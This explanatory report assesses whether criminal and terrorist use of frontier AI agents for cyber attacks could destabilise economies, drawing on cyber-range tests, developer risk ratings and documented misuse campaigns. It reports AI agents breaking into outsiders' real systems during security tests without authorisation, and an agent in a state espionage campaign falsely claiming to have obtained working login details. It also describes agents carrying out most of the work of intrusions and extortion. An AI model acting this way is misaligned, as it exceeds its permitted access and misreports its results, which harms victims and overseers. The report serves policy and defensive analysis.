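# Cyber misuse of frontier AI agents by criminal and terrorist groups, and the risk to economic and political stability

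## The argument and its terms

Cyber misuse of frontier AI means using the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time to break into computer systems, steal from them or shut them down. These models now work as agents, which use software tools to take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. An agent that can repair a company's software can also look for ways to break into it. Many officials and researchers argue that criminals or terrorists could get hold of such agents and do enough damage to destabilize an economy or a government.

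The argument has five premises.

1. Capability: frontier agents can carry out serious cyber attacks largely on their own.
2. Access: criminal or terrorist groups can obtain agents that good.
3. Motive: some of these groups would use them to do large-scale harm, or would do it by accident while looking for money.
4. Consequence: the damage can spread from the first victims through an economy or a state.
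5. Defence: protection will not improve fast enough to prevent this.

If all five hold, non-state groups with AI agents threaten economic and political stability.

The argument depends heavily on a claim about labour. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, holds that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that frontier AI is removing that limit. A gang with ten capable people can work on only so many victims, so it picks the ones most worth the trouble. If agents do the specialists' work, the limit becomes the price of computing, and the gang can attack more victims, including poorer ones. Meserole (2026) raised the threat to poorer victims with a committee of the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape*, and expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to become worth attacking. Meserole heads the Frontier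 Model Forum, an association of six large AI developers. The argument is strongest when it combines the two effects, because many thinly defended essential services could then fail at about the same time without anyone having to defeat a well-guarded bank.

### Flaws, fixes, ransoms and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do things they should not be able to do. For example, a hotel's electronic door locks might have a fault that makes them accept some cards they should refuse. The fault exists whether or not anyone has noticed it, and every hotel with the same locks has it too. An exploit is a working means of using the flaw, such as a card that reliably opens the doors. Turning a known vulnerability into an exploit has usually taken rare skill.

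A patch is an update that fixes a flaw in software, and it protects only the computers on which it is installed. In May 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry infected over 230,000 computers in 150 countries in a single day through a flaw in Microsoft's software. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw months earlier, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025-2027*. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists for it.

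WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment. A dental practice, for example, might find its appointment book and patient records unreadable and a demand for money on the screen. A good backup used to solve most of the problem. In 2019, a gang called Maze published files it had copied from an American company that had missed its payment deadlines. Since then, gangs have commonly threatened to release data as well as locking it, and some now steal data and threaten to release it without locking anything.

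A chatbot answers a question about trains to Lyon, while an AI agent asked to get someone there by Friday searches the timetables, finds the cheap train full, tries a later one, fills in the form and pays. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, defines agents by this loop of acting, observing the result and choosing the next action. The loop matters because an intrusion is a long series of small steps, many of which fail on the first try. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, still attributed the limits of autonomous attacks to models losing track of where they were and being unable to recover from simple errors.

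The argument concerns misuse, in which a person uses an agent for a harmful purpose. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates misuse from mistakes and misalignment, in which an agent takes actions that nobody intended. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found misalignment in four incidents it disclosed in 2026. In these incidents, Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during security tests, although nobody had meant them to.

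### Criminals, terrorists, proxies and states

The usual way to sort attackers is by motive. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) describes states as mostly pursuing geopolitical aims, criminals as seeking money, and terrorist groups as driven by ideological violence. It also ranks them by skill. States are usually at the top, with dedicated staff and long planning. Organised criminals vary widely, though the better groups have support departments and can reach large numbers of victims. Terrorists are near the bottom, with political activists and thrill-seekers, and rely on tools that take little skill to use. Their attacks often have no lasting effect beyond harm to the target's reputation, though they have occasionally done physical and financial damage.

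The groups with the most destructive aims have had the least ability to carry them out. The argument assumes that AI will close this gap by adding to an attacker's power, an effect usually called uplift. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report about sabotage of AI systems, predicts that uplift will give terrorists powerful tools as models improve. It also notes that these groups are currently held back by a shortage of resources and by the risks of attacking, which are retaliation that could destroy foreign groups and prison for domestic ones.

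Some groups do not fit the scheme. Evil Corp, a Russian criminal gang formally formed in 2014, stole over $100 million from banks and financial institutions in more than 40 countries. Britain's National Crime Agency found that some members also had close links to the Russian state, and that before 2019 Russian intelligence services tasked the gang with attacks and espionage against NATO allies. *Evil Corp* (2024), the agency's report on the gang, lists healthcare, government and critical national infrastructure among the sectors it harmed. State involvement can also be less direct. According to the Canadian ransomware assessment, some states give criminals resources and protection, while others quietly let them operate as long as the crimes suit the state's interests and the victims live elsewhere.

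A state proxy is a non-state group that a state supports, directs or tolerates. Whether a group is acting as a proxy is easiest to judge for each attack separately. A gang that picks a bank to rob is committing an ordinary crime, but if an intelligence service picked the target, the state is acting through the gang. The difference matters because a patron changes two of the argument's premises: it can give a gang tools the gang could not have got alone, and it can pay for damage that no victim would pay to undo. Patronage also restrains gangs, because one that stays out of prison only while a government allows it has good reason not to wreck an economy that the government trades with.

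AI developers are often vague about which of these people they have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, extracted every description of an attacker from the published safety policies of twelve developers as they stood in April 2026. For cyber attacks, Amazon's policy referred to a moderately skilled person with undergraduate-level knowledge, and Google DeepMind's to well-resourced state actors. Magic, a smaller developer, was unusually exact, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. The policies of Anthropic, Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no cyber attacker. These descriptions matter because a model that adds nothing to the work of a state's best hackers might make a gang of amateurs far more capable, so nobody can judge whether a model is dangerous without specifying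 who would use it.

### How the argument became official

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model had already found thousands of serious ones. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic provided the model for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in credits to cover their use. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was concerned the model made large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

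That announcement contains most of the five premises. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly "beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and thought the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It warned that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. It assumed the motive premise, that somebody would want to misuse these capabilities, without arguing for it. A developer has a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, but Anthropic also gave up revenue by refusing to sell this one to the public. It argued that the same capabilities would let defenders find and fix flaws first, and hoped defenders would gain a lasting advantage. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that about 50 initial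 partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, and announced the scheme's extension to some 150 more organisations.

Governments followed on 22 June, when the heads of six cyber security agencies signed a joint statement to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The agencies belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their heads wrote that AI lowers barriers for "malicious actors", makes attacks faster and more complex, and shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. They expected frontier models to exceed what the industry anticipated and to transform both attack and defence within months rather than years.

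People have read more into that sentence than it contains. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that models capable of wreaking havoc were months from being publicly available, and Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the warning to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The agencies did not write the first, and they named no state, criminal group or terrorist group. They mentioned "major operational and financial crises" in a passage telling organisations to prepare so that a breach does not escalate into one, which concerns individual companies and public bodies more than national economies. As they acknowledged, most of their advice was familiar (install patches sooner, retire old systems, limit who has access).

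The agencies also cited no evidence of their own, such as an incident, test result or figure, and CyberScoop noted that they did not appeal to secret sources either. The warning still has value because these agencies see intelligence that outsiders do not, but the public has to take their word for it. Two days later, one signatory, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), added that defenders' time to respond had shrunk from "days or weeks to hours" in some cases, and that AI was already helping less skilled attackers carry out more sophisticated attacks. These official statements cover capability and the urgency of defence, but not whether a criminal group would or could bring down an economy.

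### Where the argument can break

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If someone thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 59 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a person can find each premise plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. Even so, a one-in-three chance of a national crisis would be enough to justify action.

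The premises must also be true of the same group and the same model at the same time. A writer can easily combine the capability of an unreleased laboratory model, the access offered by an older model that anyone can download, the motive of a terrorist group and the consequences of an attack by a state. Each part may be true even if no actual attacker fits the whole description.

AI agents may not be capable enough to attack the targets that matter most. In November *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reported that models had carried out multistep attacks on their own against simulated networks without active defences, but could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target. That finding does not cover poorly defended targets such as Meserole's small water utility, and such limits have been changing quickly.

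Open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall, have trailed the best closed models. CyberScoop put the lag at six to eight months, while Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year. The delay helps defenders only if they use it to find and patch the worst flaws. If they do, the model that eventually reaches a gang will face harder targets than the model that alarmed Anthropic in April.

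Criminals who live off ransoms have little motive to destroy an economy deliberately, because a ruined victim cannot pay. The risk that they will damage one as a by-product is much harder to dismiss. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that ransomware has already halted health services and fuel pipelines. In 2022, one ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency.

The damage from even very costly crime may never spread in the way the consequence premise requires. Anthropic's rough guess is that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, which the world economy absorbs. The paper on export controls calls cyber incidents a macroeconomic risk, relying on a warning from the International Monetary Fund that attacks on financial institutions could threaten financial stability. That warning raises a possibility but doesn't demonstrate how it would happen.

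Sensible people disagree most about the defence premise, because attackers and defenders can use the same agents. Zhang stresses that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to guard everything. But a patch protects every system where it is installed from all attackers who relied on the flaw.

Most of these objections do not defeat a more modest conclusion, that AI will make cybercrime more frequent and more costly. This conclusion does not depend on damage spreading through an economy, and the motive needs no separate argument because criminals already want money. It requires only that agents save criminals time, even if they cannot complete attacks unaided, and that defenders leave enough weak targets. There is also more evidence for it. Meserole told Congress that relatively unsophisticated criminals were already making money with AI, in part by selling ransomware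 that AI had written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminal groups use AI in their operations, but could not establish that it had increased the overall scale or severity of attacks. Part of the difficulty is that cybercrime was growing anyway. Ransomware incidents known to the Canadian authorities rose by an average of 26 per cent a year between 2021 and 2024, before agents of the present strength existed, so a further rise would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

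## What tests show AI models can do in cyber attacks

Testers have three main ways to measure how well an AI model can attack computers. They can set it puzzles, ask it to find flaws in real software, or put it in a simulated network and see how far it gets. Much of the best public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation that tests frontier models and does not sell any itself. In April 2026 it reported that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network. By December two models could break into a network that specialists had designed to keep intruders out. Nobody was on duty in either network to stop the model, and the main dispute about these tests is how much that matters.

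### Puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a tester hides a short text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. This makes the results easy to mark. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years earlier, and that no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time.

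A puzzle is easier than a real attack partly because the tester guarantees that there is something to find, and knowing this changes how a solver searches. Puzzles also test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. Puzzles are also becoming less useful for comparing the strongest models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, suggests that models may soon solve nearly all of them.

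The answers to public puzzles can also end up in a model's training data. This may explain part of the 100 per cent score that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra achieved on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Because of this concern, OpenAI built a private version from 20 severe flaws that had become public more recently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's July model, while producing much less text. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised.

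The AI Security Institute also estimates the length of task a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May that newer models had already exceeded the institute's projections.

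### Flaws in real software

When a model looks for unknown flaws in software that people use, there is no guarantee that it has any to find. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious flaws in this kind of search. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described the model as able to find and exploit flaws on its own in almost every piece of software it examined.

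Those totals do not show how many attacks the flaws would have allowed. Some severe flaws are in parts of a program that an outsider would struggle to reach, and others can be exploited only under conditions that few users' computers meet. The figures also come from the company that makes the model, although one piece of outside evidence is consistent with them. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June. There were probably many flaws to fix, though AI need not have found all of them.

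Irregular, an outside evaluator, tests whether models can reach specific goals on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra's success rate on easy challenges was 63 per cent, against 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates were 30 and 15 per cent on medium challenges, and 39 and 17 per cent on hard ones. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite". This is the clearest sign of a limit to GPT-6 Astra's abilities, although OpenAI has since released a stronger model.

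British officials have also used AI models to look for flaws in their own systems. Over two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute used several frontier models to search a test copy of the institute's research platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several real ones. One of these, which the institute's many security specialists had missed, would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, ran similar sessions on the government's public code. Their report on the sessions, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), warns that a model with a high benchmark score will not necessarily be good at finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

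### Flaws in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. In July, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

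*Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that outsiders could check the HAWK attack much more easily than the AES result. The attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can run it and see whether it works. The AES result is a subtle saving in effort. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but human experts may still need to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

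On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in parts of the cryptography the internet now relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms, and correcting code will not remove them. The companies therefore support a faster move to newer standards that use different mathematics.

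The statement named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot work out which systems are exposed or how much computing an attack would take. The amount of computing matters because a mathematical shortcut can reduce it a thousandfold and still leave the attack infeasible. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the newer American standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

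The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December three US federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day one of the three, the National Security Agency, issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both assessments could be right if an attack costs too much to use on ordinary people but is worth the money to a state that wants another government's secrets. In that case, few criminals could afford it.

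The announcement is strong evidence of what unreleased models can do when expert researchers use them, but much weaker evidence of what a gang could do, because a gang has neither the models nor the methods. However, two companies reached such findings separately, so other well-equipped laboratories may be able to as well. The companies made a similar point when they wrote that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

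### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to complete an attack by itself. For its early ranges, the AI Security Institute had experts arrange machines, services and vulnerabilities into a chain, and the model started with access to the network. To finish, a model has to plan, remember what it has learned and recover when something fails. As recently as February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that agents did these things badly.

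The institute's range The Last Ones represents a small company with weak defences. An attack on it has 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a range that includes equipment that controls industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems it had to get through first, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

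The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete The Last Ones. The institute concluded that cyber skill was increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, which would make it hard for developers to improve a model's programming without also making it better at breaking into systems. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol later came close to completing The Last Ones.

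The Last Ones is flawed as a test because its designers built in a route to completion. The AI Security Institute did not build one into Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute worked on the range for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way through such a network on its own.

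GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, although more time or different instructions might have helped it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two newer models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, after an unrelated technical fault ended one other, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median time and cost as 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

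GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a hardened network, in all twelve attempts. Its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78 per cent, because at that rate it would succeed in all twelve attempts only about one time in twenty. The runs show that the model can break into Zero Energy reliably, but because they were all on the same network, they are much weaker evidence of what share of other hardened networks it could enter.

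The price may be the most important number for the argument about criminals. A run with Opus 4.6 on one of the institute's ranges cost about $85 and on average got halfway through the weakly defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra got all the way through a much harder network for $168. That covers only the use of the model. A criminal would also have to obtain a model without its safeguards, choose a victim and find a way to collect money. Even so, if real companies were as easy to enter as Zero Energy, a shortage of skilled intruders would no longer do much to limit the number of attacks.

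The institute also reported that the models did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen this on its ranges before. The reuse of known methods on a network built to be beaten does not explain the Zero Energy results well, though a sceptic could reasonably have explained earlier successes that way.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test differed from an attack on a real company. The testers switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. The network had automated security controls, but no team was watching it or responding. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no login details. In effect, the test began with an intruder already inside the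 network.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" is the top level for cyber security. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

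OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". In August it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. The evidence included sessions led by human experts, in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks that used them. In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical.

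OpenAI can release a model rated Critical, but the rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened these safeguards. It restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. In tests of attempts to get round safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection are meant to catch what the model does not refuse. OpenAI then judged the remaining risk low enough for release.

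The rating caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cyber test. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, applied it to its own model and decided which safeguards were enough. It had some reason to avoid the label, which brought delays and more interruptions for paying customers. The AI Security Institute's support counts for more, because the institute had its own evidence. It thinks the Zero Energy results show that the models can carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The set-up error weakens that evidence slightly, because the models did not have to gain initial access. OpenAI's work on the browser and the operating system does not have that problem, but it is not clear that two products count as "many"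 critical systems.

### From the range to a real network

Mythos Preview finished the cyber range The Last Ones in April. The test's main limitation, which the AI Security Institute itself pointed out, was that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

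Zero Energy partly answers that objection. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices, added automated controls and left no deliberate way in, but both Astra models still got through every time. In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* had reported that models could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target. Whether that is still true depends largely on whether "well-defended" means a well-built network or one that people also monitor.

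Human defenders could make a large difference, because they may notice what an intruder is doing. Suppose that an attack takes 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and that each step has a 5 per cent chance of alerting somebody who then shuts the attacker out. Only about 19 per cent of attacks would reach the end. If the chance were 1 per cent per step, about 72 per cent would. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a model that always succeeds on an unmonitored network could still fail often on a monitored one. Zero Energy does not estimate how likely the Astra models are to be detected, and it did not test whether they could stay hidden, keep their access or do lasting damage.

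But the same figures are less reassuring for anyone who is not a specific target. A gang that will rob anybody can accept four failures in five if each attempt costs little, whereas a spy who needs one ministry's files may get only one chance, which an alarm could ruin. Speed also matters, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would fit comfortably into a weekend and its fastest into a night. A company whose staff don't read security alerts until Monday morning might therefore have no working defence against it.

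Because the models started with extra access, Zero Energy did not measure how well they break in from outside. The institute plans to test that separately in the next version. This gap matters less because a real attacker may not have to start from outside either. In RAND's tests, one AI model used progress that a different model had already made against the same target. An attacker could get a similar start at a company that has only half cleaned up after an earlier intrusion.

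It is harder to judge how models would perform on unfamiliar systems. Zero Energy had no cloud services or real users and was smaller than most company networks, which left the models fewer ways in but also less to search. Real networks contain old equipment, forgotten accounts and undocumented repairs, any of which might confuse an agent or let it in. Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, although most of them did so by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Those cases show that models can get into carelessly protected real systems, but not that they can defeat a competent security team. They also provide no success rate, because nobody has counted the real systems that models tried and failed to enter.

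The tests could also understate what the models can do. The AI Security Institute calls its December results "a floor, not a ceiling". In April it found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the computing limit, so it would probably have done better with a higher limit. Skilled attackers could also help an agent at the points where it fails, which none of these ranges measured.

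The tests had no defenders, so it remains unproven, and there is good reason to doubt, that an agent could quietly take over one of the best-defended organisations, such as a large bank with a security team working around the clock. But the tests now strongly support the premise that agents can take over weaker targets with nobody watching, such as the small water utilities that worried Meserole, because Zero Energy was probably better protected in every other respect than many of them.

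How long that will last is uncertain. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", and the institute has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year. The NCSC responded to the result with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The lack of defenders in these tests is not a good reason to dismiss the threat, because nobody has yet tested whether defenders would stop these models, and the models have passed most of the tests they were given this year.

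## What criminals have done with AI so far

Criminals have used AI in real attacks since at least 2025, at first mostly to help them prepare and more recently to carry out the attacks themselves. They have often used cheaper or older models than those that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest range, and have mostly targeted victims who had not fixed familiar weaknesses. Until this autumn, much of the evidence came from AI companies that caught people misusing their models. Since September, government agencies and security firms have reported a sharp rise in attacks by AI agents, but they have rarely named the attackers or measured the damage.

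### From assistant to operator

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Claude helped with the break-ins, chose which files to take, worked out from the victims' finances how much to demand, and drafted the threats. A gang would normally divide that work among several people, so the case fits the claim that agents remove the shortage of skilled labour. Anthropic did not publish the total paid, so it is unclear how profitable the scheme was.

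The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was a state operation. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese government, and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group tried to enter about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Some accounts reported all the attempts as successes, including the *November cyber roundup* from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), which described the hackers as infiltrating around 30 organisations.

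The 80 to 90 per cent figure is the agent's share of the labour, and people still made some of the most important decisions. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later Anthropic study, that the human operators set the strategy and directed the final extraction of data. The agent explored networks and decided what to try next without waiting for instructions. It also made mistakes that somebody had to catch, such as claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. Outsiders cannot check the percentage, because Anthropic did not publish the records behind it. Even if it is right, the campaign shows what an agent could do for a state group able to build elaborate software around it, which many gangs could not have done in 2025.

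Google saw less dramatic misuse in the same period. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, covered the last quarter of 2025 and found that hackers working for North Korea, Iran, China and Russia used Google's Gemini models to research targets, write convincing fake emails and fix code. None of the state-backed or propaganda groups that Google follows had gained a breakthrough capability that fundamentally changed the threat. Criminals were increasingly interested in agents, and one tool on offer could supposedly create them, but Google had no evidence of anyone using those abilities in a real attack. Google also found malware that used Gemini to write part of its code while running. It was probably an experiment by one person or a small group with limited skill.

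Google's findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because each company mainly sees the users of its own models, and Google was judging the threat as a whole while Anthropic was describing its worst case. Google's conclusion is also old, since it describes the end of 2025, several months before any model completed one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

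Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, one of the largest published samples of attackers' use of AI. The sample excludes other accounts banned for the same reason in that period, because the researchers chose only those with enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They scored each account from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm.

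Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Some 560 of them, or 67.3 per cent, used AI to develop malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 scored 10.5 points higher on average than the others. During the year, use shifted slightly from building tools towards work that implied the user was already inside a network. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half to 56 per cent in the second.

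Better detection could explain much of that last increase. If users had become no more dangerous but Anthropic had become twice as likely to catch those rated medium or higher, that group's share of the sample would still have risen from 33 to about 50 per cent. If Anthropic had become slightly more than two and a half times as likely to catch them, that would explain the whole rise. The researchers accept that better detection may have contributed, but do not estimate by how much. They put more weight on the shift towards work inside networks, which they also saw among users of low and moderate skill.

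The paper's boldest claim is that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates the most dangerous users from the rest. Orchestration means building software that lets a model link the stages of an attack and carry them out by itself. The Chinese state group received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Across all 832 accounts, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it explained about 8 per cent of the variation in risk by that measure.

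That correlation is weaker evidence than it first appears. Claude graded users' skill from their requests and tool use, and errors in those grades would tend to hide a real link between skill and risk. The sample also leaves out anyone Anthropic did not catch, and the most skilled attackers may be the best at avoiding detection. The main example of orchestration comes from a state group, which probably had capable engineers. The study gives defenders good reason not to dismiss users who seem unskilled, but it does not show that an unskilled gang could have run the Chinese campaign.

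The published results also do not separate criminals from spies or count the organisations the users broke into. The harm score combines damage that happened with damage that might have happened. The study is therefore much better evidence of what attackers asked a model to do than of what they achieved.

### The rise since September 2026

On 22 September, Martin reported that no rise in attacks had yet matched the summer's record patching. But on 24 November, three NCSC officials described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). Organisations in several sectors had reported intrusions by people using software that directs an AI model through an attack. Its makers designed it for security testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission.

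Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Officials saw no new kinds of weakness, however, and thought the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The effects on victims ranged from outages to intrusions into their systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had earlier forecast that AI tools would increase the volume of attacks on unpatched systems by 2027.

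The officials also found that attackers were using cheap open-weight models or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports similar findings from the security firm CrowdStrike, which is following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In one case, an attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave an agent only rudimentary instructions. The agent found a flaw and broke in within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui said older models with weak safeguards had worked well enough for many attackers. The autumn's attacks therefore do not depend on criminals getting hold of a model like Mythos Preview or GPT-6.2 Astra, and they cannot show what criminals would do with one.

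The first of two FBI notices, issued on 13 November, was about a single open-source tool for security testing. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of news coverage, reports that attackers were misusing the tool within weeks of its July release, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes the tool as one example of a wider shift to largely automated attacks. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The notice describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement.

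The FBI named no victims or culprits and gave no number of attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was almost as vague. It said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Three agencies in two countries have now described much the same change, which is good evidence that it is real, but none has published figures that would show how large it is.

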